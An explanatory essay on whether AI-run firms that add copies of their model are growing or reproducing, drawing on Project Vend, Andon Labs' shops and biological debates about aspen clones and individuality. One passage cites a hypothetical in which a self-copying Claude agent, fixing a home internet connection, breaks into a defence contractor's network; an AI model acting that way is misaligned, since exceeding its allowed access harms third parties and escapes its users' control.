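# Growth or reproduction: how to count AI-run firms that expand by adding copies of themselves

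## AI-run firms, added instances, and why evolution needs a count

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make most of the decisions, both in managing the business and in doing its work, whoever legally owns it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, a bank account or a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. To add capacity, an AI-run firm can start another copy of the model that already runs it, whereas a firm staffed by humans has to recruit and train people.

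A firm that goes from ten copies to a thousand might be one thing that has grown, as people often say of an aspen grove whose trunks all came from a single seed, or it might be a population that has had offspring. The choice matters for applying evolutionary theory to such firms, because natural selection depends on some things reproducing more than others, and measuring how often a thing has reproduced requires first defining what the thing is.

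### AI-run firms in 2026

The best-documented case is a small shop that began with a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revealed in June 2025 that it had set up the shop with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. A Claude model called Claudius ran the shop, and at first it lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the partners brought in newer models, a customer database, an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost, and a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and then branches in New York and London. People still stocked the shelves and had to rescue the agents from bad deals, including a plan to lock in a price for onions in advance that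 would have broken a 1958 US law.

Andon Labs then opened businesses in larger premises. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of its newer businesses has a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, a Claude-based agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs formally employs them. Luna started with $100,000. By September 2026 about $60,000 remained, and revenue was well below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by a Google Gemini agent called Mona, has done no better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases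 on most days in November, and an AI bill that matched or exceeded revenue on many days.

People disagree about how far these agents are in charge. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the businesses have no human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists hiring, scheduling, purchasing and the bank account among the things Luna controls, and describes Luna turning to staff or a human "Board" for physical tasks. The SFGate reporter got the impression that people had to approve Luna's decisions, and one clerk felt he was more or less running the store himself. An agent's description of its own powers is weak evidence against the accounts of people who work beside it, so Andon Market is probably a borderline case under the definition.

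Other businesses run firms for customers as a service. Polsia, which Ben Broca operates without employees, offers customers an AI "co-founder" that builds a product from their idea, fixes bugs, answers support requests and buys advertising. Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, repeats Broca's figure of $4.5 million in annualised revenue but is openly sceptical of such figures. By July Polsia had 10,000 paying customers, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Wall Street Journal report. In September Andon Labs opened its own platform, Pion, as a research preview for anyone who wants to hand a company over to agents.

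AI-run firms exist, mostly as small, subsidised experiments. In these cases, people decided where the next one would open. Anthropic extended Project Vend because staff in other offices felt left out, and Andon Labs' founders signed the lease on Luna's shop.

### What happens when a firm adds an instance

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. Ordinary use does not change them. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own context, which is the text the model processes as it works. To add an instance, an operator loads the same weights onto more chips or, if the chips already hold them, opens another session on the same hardware. The new instance starts with a fresh context, to which the operator's software adds instructions (to handle purchasing, for example) and a description of the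 available tools. If the firm keeps shared records, the instance can read them and often add to them, which is how one instance's work affects another's.

So two instances of one model have the same weights but may differ in everything else. Project Vend shows that these other differences can matter a little or a lot. To stop Claudius giving away stock, the partners added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic attributed Seymour's blind spots to the model it shared with Claudius. A merchandise agent called Clothius, which had its own design tools and a clearly separate job, was more successful.

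Much of what a firm knows can be copied with the model's weights. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, observes that a model's unspoken know-how sits in its weights and so transfers easily from one machine to another, while a person's stays with the person. But each shop also relies on its own records and habits, which the weights don't contain unless someone trains them in. Mona, an AI running a café, ordered supplies the café did not need, including 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suggests in Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context. Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that someone had to remind Luna, the AI manager, of the policy it had written before it dismissed a worker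 who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Copying one of these businesses therefore requires its template, the saved material from which an operator can start an instance or a whole firm. The template consists of the weights, instructions, tools and stored memory. Even a complete template leaves out the lease, the staff and the customers. A daughter firm is one that starts from another firm's template and then runs on its own budget and decisions.

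The weights can also change while the firm carries on. Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and Anthropic still treated it as the same shopkeeper. Broca, who was losing money on many customers because of Claude's usage fees, switched to free Chinese models. The operators don't describe these changes as the end of one business and the start of another, which is what they would be if a firm were just its model.

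One system can now launch instances in large numbers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer advertised in early 2026 swarms of up to 100 sub-agents for a single complex task. They also imagine a household in 2030 where a Claude agent copies itself seventeen times to fix a slow internet connection, and one of the AIs involved breaks into a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen because a court has to decide what to penalise. Knowing how the copies started does not determine how many agents there are.

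### Patel's automated firm and Branwen's question

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay written with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how AI-run firms might work, though he is only 25% sure that the description is roughly right. He argues that people who think about advanced AI focus too much on how clever a single model will be and too little on the fact that it is digital, so firms can copy it, merge what the copies learn, and scale the whole thing up.

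Patel's central example is an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Copies of it replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change, answer customers and conduct negotiations. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. Google then operates far more like "the product of a single mind" than any large company can today. The example describes one firm growing, however many copies there are.

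Patel writes that nobody can make a hundred copies of a gifted founder, give each of them $100 million and send each into a different industry, but that an AI founder could have copies of itself design the batteries and repair the cars. Where someone else is better suited to the job, that person's AI equivalent could supply "the template for a new descendant organization". Within a paragraph, Patel has moved from copies that fill posts inside a company to copies that found new companies, without giving a rule for telling when one becomes the other. Patel also asks whether a firm might run an evolutionary process on its own departments, giving more money and computing power to those that perform well. In that case, the units under selection are departments rather than whole firms or single copies.

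The biological language comes from a question by the essayist Gwern Branwen, which Patel quotes at length. Branwen asks why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market, and why today's businesses are not all descendants of one superb company of fifty years ago, with the rest long since bankrupt or bought up. Branwen answers that corporations vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate themselves, because they consist of people, and people are not "interchangeable, easily copied widgets". Patel argues that AI-run firms do not face this obstacle, because they consist of things that can be copied.

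That step is plausible for the part of a firm that fits in a template, and much less so for a shop with a three-year lease and no passing trade. Branwen's answer also changes the meaning of replication. Branwen suggests that a corporation may be unable to replicate itself even "over time", and that this is why companies grow rigid with age. Here replication means that a firm stays like itself from one decade to the next. In the question about cloning, it meant that one firm gives rise to others, and a company could stay exactly like itself without ever doing that.

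### What natural selection requires

Biologists usually give three conditions for evolution by natural selection, in a form that goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The first is variation among the members of a population. The second is heredity, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large. The third is that some kinds leave more offspring than others, in a way related to the variation. A set of things that meets these conditions is a Darwinian population, and its members are Darwinian individuals. Because the conditions do not mention genes or living tissue, people can apply them to firms.

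Animal breeders predict the response to selection with the formula R = h²S. S, the selection differential, is the average of a trait among the parents, each weighted by its number of offspring, minus the average in the whole population they came from. The heritability, h², is the slope of the line that relates offspring's trait values to their parents'. R is the expected change in the average from one generation to the next. Every term involves an average over individuals or a link between parent and offspring, so none has a value until someone decides what the individuals are and which came from which.

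Project Vend's spread from San Francisco to New York and London shows the difficulty on a small scale. If the three branches are one firm, a difference in prices between London and New York is variation within one individual, like the difference between sunlit and shaded leaves on one tree, and selection among firms cannot act on it. If they are three firms, the same difference is variation in a population of three. Anthropic's chart adds the profits of all the locations together, as one would for a single business.

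Whether an AI-run firm shows heredity also depends on how its shops are counted. A London shop that runs on the San Francisco shop's model and instructions will resemble it closely. That resemblance is inheritance of a fidelity few animals approach if London counts as an offspring, but only consistency within one firm if it counts as a branch. Even if London is an offspring, its model weights may be little evidence of heredity. Suppose that every shop in a market rents the same model from the same provider. A daughter firm then shares its weights with every unrelated competitor as well as with its parent, so the weights don't make it resemble its parent *more than* the rest of the population. Any heredity that selection among those shops could use would have to come from the instructions, the tools and the stored memory.

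The number of offspring a firm has depends on what counts as an individual. The San Francisco shop has no offspring if New York and London are parts of it, and two if they are its daughters. If the individuals are instances, neither number applies, and the count has to include Seymour Cash, Clothius and any other instance the business has started, wherever it ran. Whether one kind of AI-run firm is "fitter" than another can therefore depend on the way of counting, even when nothing the firms have done is different.

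### Three possible answers

One answer is to count the firm as a single individual and its added instances as new parts of it. The natural example is Patel's version of Google, in which copies of one chief executive run the whole firm and pool what they learn. On this view, such a firm could grow to make up half an economy without reproducing.

Another possibility is that the firm reproduces and its offspring are other firms. The term "descendant organization" suggests this reading, which also fits the definition of a daughter firm as a new business made from an old template, with its own budget and decisions. Arbel and colleagues also count firms in their proposal for "A-corps", companies that humans would own and AIs would run. They expect badly governed A-corps to run out of money and computing power and so "die", while better organised ones survive. The number of instances in each A-corp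 does not affect that argument.

The instances themselves might instead be the reproducing individuals. When one instance launches seventeen more, each new running copy has its own context, and the firm is more like the population's habitat. On this view, a successful firm is one in which instances multiply.

Some of these answers are compatible. When a tree grows, its cells reproduce, and biologists don't have to choose between the two descriptions. Likewise, the expansion of an AI-run firm could be growth for the firm and reproduction for its instances, provided that the instances have offspring in the sense that selection requires. But it is wrong to count copies when measuring how fast a firm reproduces and then count firms when asking what has evolved.

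## Does an exact copy count as a new individual? Aspens, strawberries and dandelions

Many plants grow what look like new plants directly out of old ones, and for more than two centuries people have disagreed about whether the result is one larger plant or several. The philosopher Ellen Clarke, in *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory*, quotes Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, who in 1800 called a tree "a family or swarm of individual plants". Later botanists often treated a whole grove of trees as one individual instead. A common reason was that the trees are genetically identical, and the same reasoning might seem to make all the instances that run on the same weights one individual.

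### How aspens and strawberries spread

A quaking aspen (*Populus tremuloides*) spreads through its roots, which can extend 15 metres. Buds on the roots send up shoots called suckers, and each sucker can grow into a full-sized tree. The old tree and the new one may keep exchanging water and nutrients through their shared roots. A strawberry spreads above ground by a thin stem called a runner, which puts down roots some way from the parent. The young plant then has its own roots, so it can survive when the runner breaks.

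In 1977 the botanist John Harper introduced two terms for counting plants that spread by cloning. A ramet is one plant unit produced by clonal spread, such as a single aspen trunk with its branches. A genet is all the ramets that descend from one seed. A thousand aspen trunks from one seed are a thousand ramets and one genet, and a botanist can count both without deciding which is the individual. Growers also make ramets by taking cuttings. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives the example of Red Delicious apple trees, which are all ramets of one tree that lived in Iowa.

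The largest known aspen genet is Pando, in Fishlake National Forest in Utah. It has about 47,000 trunks on 42.6 hectares, and the Natural History Museum of Utah puts its weight at just over 13 million pounds, or about 5,900 tonnes. A trunk lives 110 years on average, but the roots keep sending up replacements, so the genet can be far older than any of its trunks.

How much older is uncertain. The most recent genetic study, *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, estimates the age from mutations that arose after the original seed sprouted. The more the trunks differ, the longer ago they had a common ancestor. The researchers found 3,942 apparent mutations in 89 samples from across the clone. As a check, they sequenced a dozen other samples eight times each, and a single pass picked up only about a fifth of the mutations that the repeats revealed. If the main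 survey missed four-fifths of the real mutations, Pando is about 36,000 years old, but if four-fifths of the mutations it found were errors, Pando is about 17,000. A second set of samples, taken closer together, widened the range to 12,000–37,000 years.

The reviewers for the journal eLife were not convinced. One objected that the researchers had borrowed their mutation rate from another tree species. This reviewer also noted that neighbouring trunks were barely more alike than distant ones, and took this as a sign that many of the mutations were false positives. The journal called *Mosaic of somatic mutations* useful but its evidence on age incomplete. Nobody disputes that Pando is a single genet, and the other reviewer praised how well the data separated it from its neighbours.

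The museum calls Pando one tree because "the group is genetically identical and behaves as one tree". The trunks' behaviour, such as changing leaves at the same time, is evidence about how closely they work together. Genetic identity is a separate reason that would apply even if the trunks functioned independently.

### The argument that clonal spread is only growth

Godfrey-Smith sets out a line of reasoning that makes it seem natural to count a whole genet as one individual. It goes in four steps:

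1. An oak is one individual, however many branches it has.
2. An aspen grove is built like an oak. It has a different shape, and its connections are underground where nobody sees them.
3. Neither shape nor visibility should affect how many individuals there are. The grove is therefore one individual, and its trunks are like the oak's branches.
4. A violet's runners are thinner than an aspen's roots and break more easily, but the violet makes new ramets by the same process. All the ramets of a violet are therefore one individual too.

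André Ariew and Richard Lewontin drew the last conclusion in 2004, but others had reached it earlier. Cook wrote in 1980 that an entire clone is a single individual, which is conceived once and dies when its last stem dies. Jackson and Coates, who worked on corals and other marine invertebrates, wrote in 1986 that genets are "the fundamental units of populations upon which natural selection acts". If they are right, an aspen that has filled a valley with suckers has had no offspring unless some of its seeds have sprouted.

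In 1977 the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that even plants grown from separate seeds can be parts of one individual. Dandelions can make seeds without fertilisation, and these seeds have the same genes as the mother plant. Janzen proposed that all the dandelions that trace back to one fertilisation are a single long-lived organism, with some parts drifting as seeds while others grow, divide or die. Natural selection could have produced a plant with all these parts attached, he wrote, but scattering them suits the places where dandelions grow. He described the scattered organism as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots". He said the same of aphids, which alternate between sexual and asexual reproduction. In the asexual stage a female's eggs are genetic copies of her, so by Janzen's count her daughters and granddaughters are parts of the same insect.

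The second step is weaker than it looks. Clarke points out that the roots between aspens often rot, and that burrowing animals and sinking ground cut others. Trees isolated this way usually stay healthy, whereas a branch cut from an oak dies. Aspen roots also graft onto the roots of other genets, so the underground network does not match the boundary of a genet. But the trunks may look more separate than they are because soil hides their connections. Clarke repeats fellow philosopher Frédéric Bouchard's suggestion that an aspen forest would look something like a head of broccoli if the soil were removed.

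A defender of the argument can drop the appeal to physical connection. The fourth step already does without it, since a violet's ramets still count as one individual there after the runners have broken, and Janzen's dandelions were never joined after they left the seed head. But then something else has to make plants that may be kilometres apart a single individual. The obvious candidates are their shared genes and the seed they all came from.

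Other botanists count the ramet as the individual, because it matures and grows old and because a tree has visible edges. Still others count the root and shoot units that make up a ramet, since these can reproduce with some independence. Clarke explains the disagreement by comparing aspens with pigs. A piglet starts from a sexual union, has a clear boundary, and comes from the only pig cells that can pass traits to later generations, so counting pigs by any of these facts gives the same answer. For aspens, the individual is the genet if one counts by sexual origin, the ramet if one counts by visible boundaries, and something smaller still if one counts by the ability to pass on traits.

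### Bacteria and identical twins

Godfrey-Smith thinks people count a genet as one individual because they assume something like the principle that a new individual must differ genetically from its parent. He tests this principle on a dish of bacteria. A bacterium reproduces by dividing in two, usually with little or no genetic change. Under the principle, this division would count as growth, and the whole dish would be one scattered bacterium getting bigger.

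*Individuals*, a later textbook chapter by Godfrey-Smith, adds a toxin to the example. The dish now holds two strains of bacteria, and only one can tolerate the toxin. That strain multiplies and the other does not. This is a very clear case of natural selection, but if cell division does not count as reproduction, neither strain has more offspring than the other and no selection has occurred. The same problem arises for viruses. Bacteria and viruses clearly evolve, so the kind of reproduction that matters for evolution cannot require genetic novelty.

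The principle also fits badly with the condition of heredity. If a new individual had to be genetically new, then the more faithfully a bacterium passed on its genes, the weaker the case would be for counting its daughter cells as offspring. A bacterium that copied its genes perfectly would have no offspring.

Godfrey-Smith grants that the principle is more tempting if it applies only to plants. When a single cell divides, there is obviously one more cell, but when a plant with billions of cells adds more, it is hard to say whether they make up a new plant. A rule about genes at least provides a way to decide. But a rule for plants alone would need a reason from plant biology, because evolutionary theory in general does not provide one. It would also have no bearing on firms.

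Identical twins come from one fertilised egg, so by the genetic criterion they are one individual in two places. Most people find that absurd. Godfrey-Smith gives this objection less weight than the one from bacteria, which shows that the criterion gives the wrong answer about evolution, because a theory of evolution may have to depart from common sense. In the later chapter he suggests that each twin should have a vote in an election, but that the two might still form a single unit for some other purpose.

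Marmosets raise a different problem for counting individuals by their genes. They usually give birth to non-identical twins, whose placentas become linked in the womb, so each twin is born with a mixture of cells from both fertilised eggs. Anyone who counts by genes has to say that the two individuals are two sets of cells, each spread across both animals. David Haig, a biologist who has studied the case in detail, is sympathetic to that description. This way of counting is consistent, but neither of the individuals it counts is a whole animal that can feed or be caught by a predator.

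### Mutations within one organism

Ramets are not exactly identical genetically, although the argument so far has assumed they are. Cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and their descendants inherit those mistakes. An organism that starts from one cell therefore becomes a patchwork of cells with slightly different DNA, which is called mosaicism.

Godfrey-Smith estimates the scale of this in a human body, using rounded figures. He assumes a mutation rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA letter per cell division and a genome of 6 × 10⁹ letters, counting both sets of chromosomes, which gives about 1.8 new mutations each time a cell divides. If two cells' last common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago, the expected number of differences between them is 2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144, because mutations accumulate in both lines. Most of these differences will be in DNA that does not code for proteins. The calculation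 leaves out other kinds of mutation, some of them much more frequent, and Godfrey-Smith concludes that almost no two cells in a person are genetically identical.

Sequencing has since confirmed the general picture. *Somatic mutations in human ageing*, a 2023 review, describes all human tissues as mosaics of genetically diverse cells, although most of the mutations have no effect. It cites a finding that smoking adds between 1,000 and more than 10,000 mutations per cell.

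Trees can carry more of this variation into the next generation than animals can. Early in life, an animal sets aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, but every branch of an oak makes its own pollen and acorns from cells that may have been dividing separately for centuries. *A genome assembly and the somatic genetic and epigenetic mutation rate* examines a wild poplar in Oregon whose two main stems had been growing separately for about 330 years. Hanlon, Otto and Aitken (2019), in *Somatic mutations substantially increase the per‐generation mutation rate in the conifer*, compared the tops and bottoms of 20 Sitka spruces that averaged 76 metres in height. They estimated roughly one mutation per 37 million DNA letters per generation, among the highest rates then known for any organism whose cells have a nucleus.

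If a single tree is not genetically uniform, a clone of trees is unlikely to be. Clarke (2012) explains in *Plant individuality* that a runner or sucker starts from many cells at once, so it can carry a mixture of genotypes into the new ramet. Doubts about the data make it unclear how much this happens in Pando. The researchers suggest that the cells that give rise to new trunks may be partly shielded from mutation.

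The champagne grape Pinot meunier is a well-understood example. The growing tip of a vine has three layers of cells. Pinot meunier is a close relative of Pinot noir with a mutation in one layer, and growers have preserved the combination for hundreds of years by taking cuttings, which include all three layers. A cell in the mutant layer of a French vine is therefore more closely related to cells in the same layer of a vine in New Zealand than to the cells next to it in its own stem. Tracing genes through these vines identifies layers of cells that run through thousands of plants, rather than individual vines.

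Requiring strict genetic uniformity rules out the genet as the individual. Richard Dawkins insisted on strict uniformity, or something close to it. According to Clarke, he concluded in 1982 that a patch of strawberries is neither one plant nor many, and that a geneticist would have to treat it as a population of cells. Requiring only close similarity makes bacteria a problem again. A bacterium's genome is about a thousand times smaller than a human's, and a newly divided bacterium usually has no new mutations. Any standard loose enough to count a human body as one individual, despite 144 differences between two of its cells, would also count a bacterium and many generations of its descendants as one individual.

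A botanist can avoid all this by defining the genet by its origin, as Clarke does. Her genet is everything that grew from one fertilised egg, even if mutations have since made its parts differ. This definition is clear, but it cannot be used to count bacteria, which do not start from fertilised eggs, and it still counts identical twins as one genet.

### Types and tokens

Philosophers distinguish a type, which is a kind of thing, from its tokens, the particular things of that kind. Two copies of this morning's newspaper are two tokens of one type. They have the same words on every page, but a reader can burn one and keep the other.

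Godfrey-Smith argues that reproduction is a matter of tokens, or particular individuals, so if one living thing produces another, there are two of them even if they are physical duplicates. For evolutionary purposes, he asks only that one can tell "who came from who, and roughly where one begins and another ends". A strawberry ramet can meet that standard even if it is genetically identical to its parent. Janzen's dandelions and aphids can too, and Godfrey-Smith counts new dandelions and aphids as offspring because each starts from a single cell.

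Janzen knew that there are many dandelions in a field, so he had not simply confused types with tokens. He claimed that the dandelions are parts of one particular thing, as leaves are parts of an oak. An oak's leaves are also separate tokens of one type, and nobody thinks that the oak reproduces each time it grows a leaf. So the distinction shows that being exactly alike does not make two things one individual, but it does not show that one is the other's offspring just because there are two of them.

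### Two firms that rent the same model

Mosaicism doesn't apply to model weights, because a computer can copy a file of weights exactly and check that it has done so. Two instances running on the same weights therefore match in a way that no two aspens do. If identical inherited material were enough to make one individual, AI instances would be the best example. But the objection from bacteria still applies, because it concerns whether perfect copies can compete with each other, and AI instances can.

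Two AI-run bicycle shops on the same street could rent the same model from the same provider but have different owners, bank accounts and records. One might regularly stock spare parts and do well, while the other doesn't and closes. If identical weights made the two shops one individual, the closure would be like an oak losing a branch, and there would have been no competition between firms. That individual would also include every other business that rents the model. Similarly, two rival growers of Red Delicious apples own separate orchards, even though all their trees are ramets of one tree from Iowa.

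One instance in the first shop answers customers and another orders stock. Both have the same weights as a third instance, from the shop that closed. Any reason to group the first two without the third must therefore be something other than the weights, such as the money and records the first two share. The comparison also counts against treating every instance as an individual merely because it is a separate copy, since the first two might still be parts of one firm.

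A difference in weights doesn't settle the question either. If the surviving shop moved its customer service to a cheaper model from another company, it would have two sets of weights and still be one shop. Similarly, a lichen is a close partnership between a fungus and algae, which are only very distantly related, yet many biologists are willing to say that the lichen itself reproduces.

One could still use Clarke's definition by origin and call all the instances from one training run a genet. That would be a sensible unit for some purposes, because a flaw in the weights would show up in both bicycle shops, much as Claudius and Seymour Cash shared blind spots in Project Vend. But the shops' owners would be competitors, and neither shop would be the other's parent.

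## Godfrey-Smith's account of reproduction as a matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith thinks no single test can distinguish reproduction from growth. Two plants can have matching genes without being one individual, and they can be separate without one being the other's offspring. Living things produce new material in many ways. Some are clearly reproduction, some are clearly growth, and others, including the way aspens spread, fall in between.

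### What counts as reproduction

Godfrey-Smith starts from a definition close to common sense. Reproduction occurs when one or more particular individuals are mainly responsible for making a new individual of broadly the same kind. The word "new" separates reproduction from growth. Requiring particular parents excludes things that form without any definite source, and requiring the same kind excludes waste and artefacts, such as a beaver's dam.

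Every part of this definition has hard cases. In aspens, it is unclear what counts as new. In ferns, it is unclear what counts as the same kind, because a fern's spore grows into a small, flat green plant that looks nothing like a fern, and this plant produces the egg and sperm from which the next fern grows. It is also doubtful whether prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, make new prions. A prion causes a normal protein of the same type to refold into the prion's shape. This adds a prion but no new protein, so it looks more like conversion than birth.

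Godfrey-Smith is permissive about such cases for evolutionary purposes. If a strawberry's ramets vary, some produce more new ramets than others, and the new ones share their parents' distinctive traits, then the faster-spreading kinds will become more common, whether the process is called growth or reproduction. He writes that if producing ramets is merely similar to reproduction, then "reproduction-like processes are enough".

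The difference between growth and reproduction is more than a matter of words, because the way new things come about also affects how much a population can evolve. Godfrey-Smith's account becomes more demanding on this point.

### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

*Individuals* divides reproducing things into three groups. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it contains the machinery that copies it, though it needs food and suitable surroundings. A virus is a scaffolded reproducer because machinery outside it does the copying. It enters a cell and causes the cell to copy the virus's genetic material and build its protein coat. Genes are scaffolded reproducers too, since cells copy them. A human being is a collective reproducer because it is made of parts that can themselves reproduce.

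The groups overlap. A human cell is mostly a simple reproducer, but it has some features of a collective one because, like other animal and plant cells, it contains mitochondria, which release energy from food. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that another cell swallowed, perhaps 1.5 billion years ago, and they still multiply partly independently of the cell.

The biologist David Queller, in a 2011 exchange with Godfrey-Smith, read this scheme as ranking scaffolded reproducers below the others, and objected. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests and leave the foster parents to raise the chicks, and males of most species depend on the reproductive machinery in the female's egg. Nobody thinks that cowbirds or males are less able to evolve. Godfrey-Smith replied that he had never ranked scaffolded reproducers lower, and that HIV, a scaffolded reproducer, is a model case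 of evolution. He thinks only that their ability to reproduce is fragile, because it depends on the scaffolding being there.

It is usually easy to tell when there is a new bacterium or virus, but harder to tell when there is a new collective. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits in two, one could say that the herd has reproduced, or that only the buffalo have. Saying that a herd is nothing more than its buffalo doesn't settle the question, because by the same reasoning the birth of a child would be nothing more than cells dividing and arranging themselves in a certain way. Anyone who thinks that humans reproduce and herds don't has to point to a difference between them.

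### Three features of reproduction by a collective

*Individuals* proposes three such differences:

- A **bottleneck** is a narrow stage in a life cycle from which the whole is rebuilt. Every human being starts as one fertilised egg.
- **Reproductive specialisation** is the restriction of founding new wholes to certain parts. A skin cell can divide, but it cannot naturally give rise to a person. Only the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, can do that.
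- **Integration** is the degree to which the parts divide labour and depend on one another.

Insect colonies show why these features matter. Paul Ryan, in a thesis on how new kinds of individual evolve, contrasts honey bees with communal sweat bees. In a honey bee colony, the queen lays almost all the eggs, and the workers tend to destroy any that other workers lay and divide the other jobs among themselves. Sweat bees share a nest, but every female can reproduce and none has a special role. So the honey bee colony has a much better claim to reproduce as a unit. Ryan also says it has a narrow bottleneck, because a single queen founds it. But she sets out with thousands of workers, so the bottleneck is narrow only in the sense that nearly all the colony's later bees descend from her.

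Godfrey-Smith scores each feature as 0, ½ or 1. Humans score 1 on all three and a loose herd scores 0 on all three. The table describes these two cases and four between them.

| Case | Bottleneck | Reproductive specialisation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One cell | High: only the germ line founds new people | High: organs depend on one another |
| Oak, reproducing by acorns | One cell | Much lower than in humans: every branch makes pollen and acorns | High: a branch dies if cut off |
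| Aspen, spreading by suckers | Partial: many cells, but far fewer than in a tree | Low, as in the oak | Trunks share roots but can often live apart |
| *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that forms colonies | One cell | High: some cells swim and others reproduce | Some, but less than in humans |
| Slime mould | None: many separate cells gather | Some: only part of the colony becomes spores | Moves as one body, but only temporarily |
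| Loose herd | None | None | Very little |

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba whose cells live separately while food is plentiful. When food runs short, up to hundreds of thousands of cells join to form a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into a stalk that releases spores. If the cells in a slug came from several earlier slugs, it has no definite parent. Without a bottleneck, it is difficult to say which slug came from which, and selection among slugs depends on those lines of descent.

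Godfrey-Smith doesn't add the three scores into a total or set a minimum for counting as reproduction. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, another participant in the 2011 exchange, counted this as a strength. One can ask whether wolf packs are becoming more or less like reproducing units over time without having to decide whether a pack reproduces.

### Why an aspen falls between growth and reproduction

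An aspen can reproduce by seed, and each seed starts from one cell. It can also send up suckers, shoots from its roots, which start from more than one cell but far fewer than a grown tree has. *Individuals* calls this "a partial fresh start". The same plant can therefore reproduce fully in one way and partially in another. Strawberry runners also have a partial bottleneck.

A bottleneck alone doesn't make a new growth even partly an offspring, since an oak's branch also starts from a small bud. A sucker grows into a whole tree, which can often survive alone and send up suckers of its own, whereas a branch is only ever part of a tree. A bottleneck separates generations only if a new whole grows from it, so one needs some idea of what the whole is before looking for its bottleneck.

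### Why a bottleneck matters for evolution

In the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins uses two imaginary seaweeds to explain the advantages of a bottleneck. Splurge-weed spreads when pieces of any size break off, drift away and keep growing. Bottle-wrack releases single-celled spores, each of which grows into a new plant.

Suppose a mutation arises in one cell of each seaweed. In splurge-weed, the mutant cell's descendants form a patch, and a piece that breaks off may include some of that patch along with ordinary tissue. The piece already has most of its structure, so the mutation can only modify what is there. In bottle-wrack, if the mutant cell becomes a spore, every cell of the next plant inherits the mutation. The mutation is also present from the start of development, when a small change can affect everything that forms later. Bottle-wrack can therefore evolve a new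 body plan much more easily than splurge-weed.

A bottleneck also gives development a fixed starting point. Every bottle-wrack goes through the same stages from spore to adult, so a gene can act at a particular stage, for example by delaying spore production until the plant is large enough to make many spores. Pieces of splurge-weed start at different sizes and with different tissues, so they don't share a sequence of stages.

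The remaining advantage is reduced competition among the parts. Cells that descend from one recent ancestor are nearly alike, so selection among them has little variation to act on. Dawkins treated a strawberry patch as a population of cells for this reason. When runners carry mixed cells into new plants, the cells compete rather than the plants.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. In this example, two colonies have four cells each, and half of the eight cells release a chemical that helps every cell in their colony. Each cell leaves two descendants, plus one for every producer in its colony, but producers leave one fewer because they make the chemical.

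- **Mixed colonies.** One colony has three producers and one free-rider, and the other has one producer and three free-riders. In the first colony, each producer leaves four descendants and the free-rider leaves five. In the second, the producer leaves two and each free-rider leaves three. That makes 14 descendants of producers and 14 of free-riders, so producers are still half of the population. The colony with more producers does better, but free-riders do better inside each colony, and the two effects cancel out.
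- **Colonies that each grew from one cell.** One colony consists entirely of producers, which leave five descendants each, and the other entirely of free-riders, which leave two each. Producers now have 20 of the 28 descendants, or about 71%.

The drawbacks and benefits of producing are the same in both cases, but producers spread in the second because free-riders no longer share a colony with them.

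A wider bottleneck leaves more genetic variation within each new colony. If *N* founding cells come at random from a well-mixed parent colony, then on average 1/*N* of the variation lies between the new colonies and the rest lies within them. With one founder, all the variation is between colonies. With two, half of it is, and with ten, a tenth. Cells in an actual runner are neighbours and often close relatives, so a colony founded by a ten-cell runner would be less mixed than this calculation implies.

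Selection between colonies may not fade as smoothly with a widening bottleneck as these figures suggest. *The Effect of Bottleneck Size on Evolution in Nested Darwinian Populations* (Nitschke, Black and colleagues, 2022) models cells that live in separate patches of food and occasionally disperse to found new ones. Earlier work had shown that if one cell founds each patch and dispersal is slow relative to how fast the food runs out, evolution favours larger patches with slower-growing cells. Nitschke and colleagues found that a somewhat wider bottleneck only slows this process, but that widening it beyond a certain point, which depends on how cells compete within a patch, reverses it. If the number of founders varies at random, even a small chance of a narrow bottleneck can prevent the reversal. A score of ½ could therefore describe a collective that evolves almost as well as one with a single-celled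 stage, or one in which competition among the parts dominates evolution.

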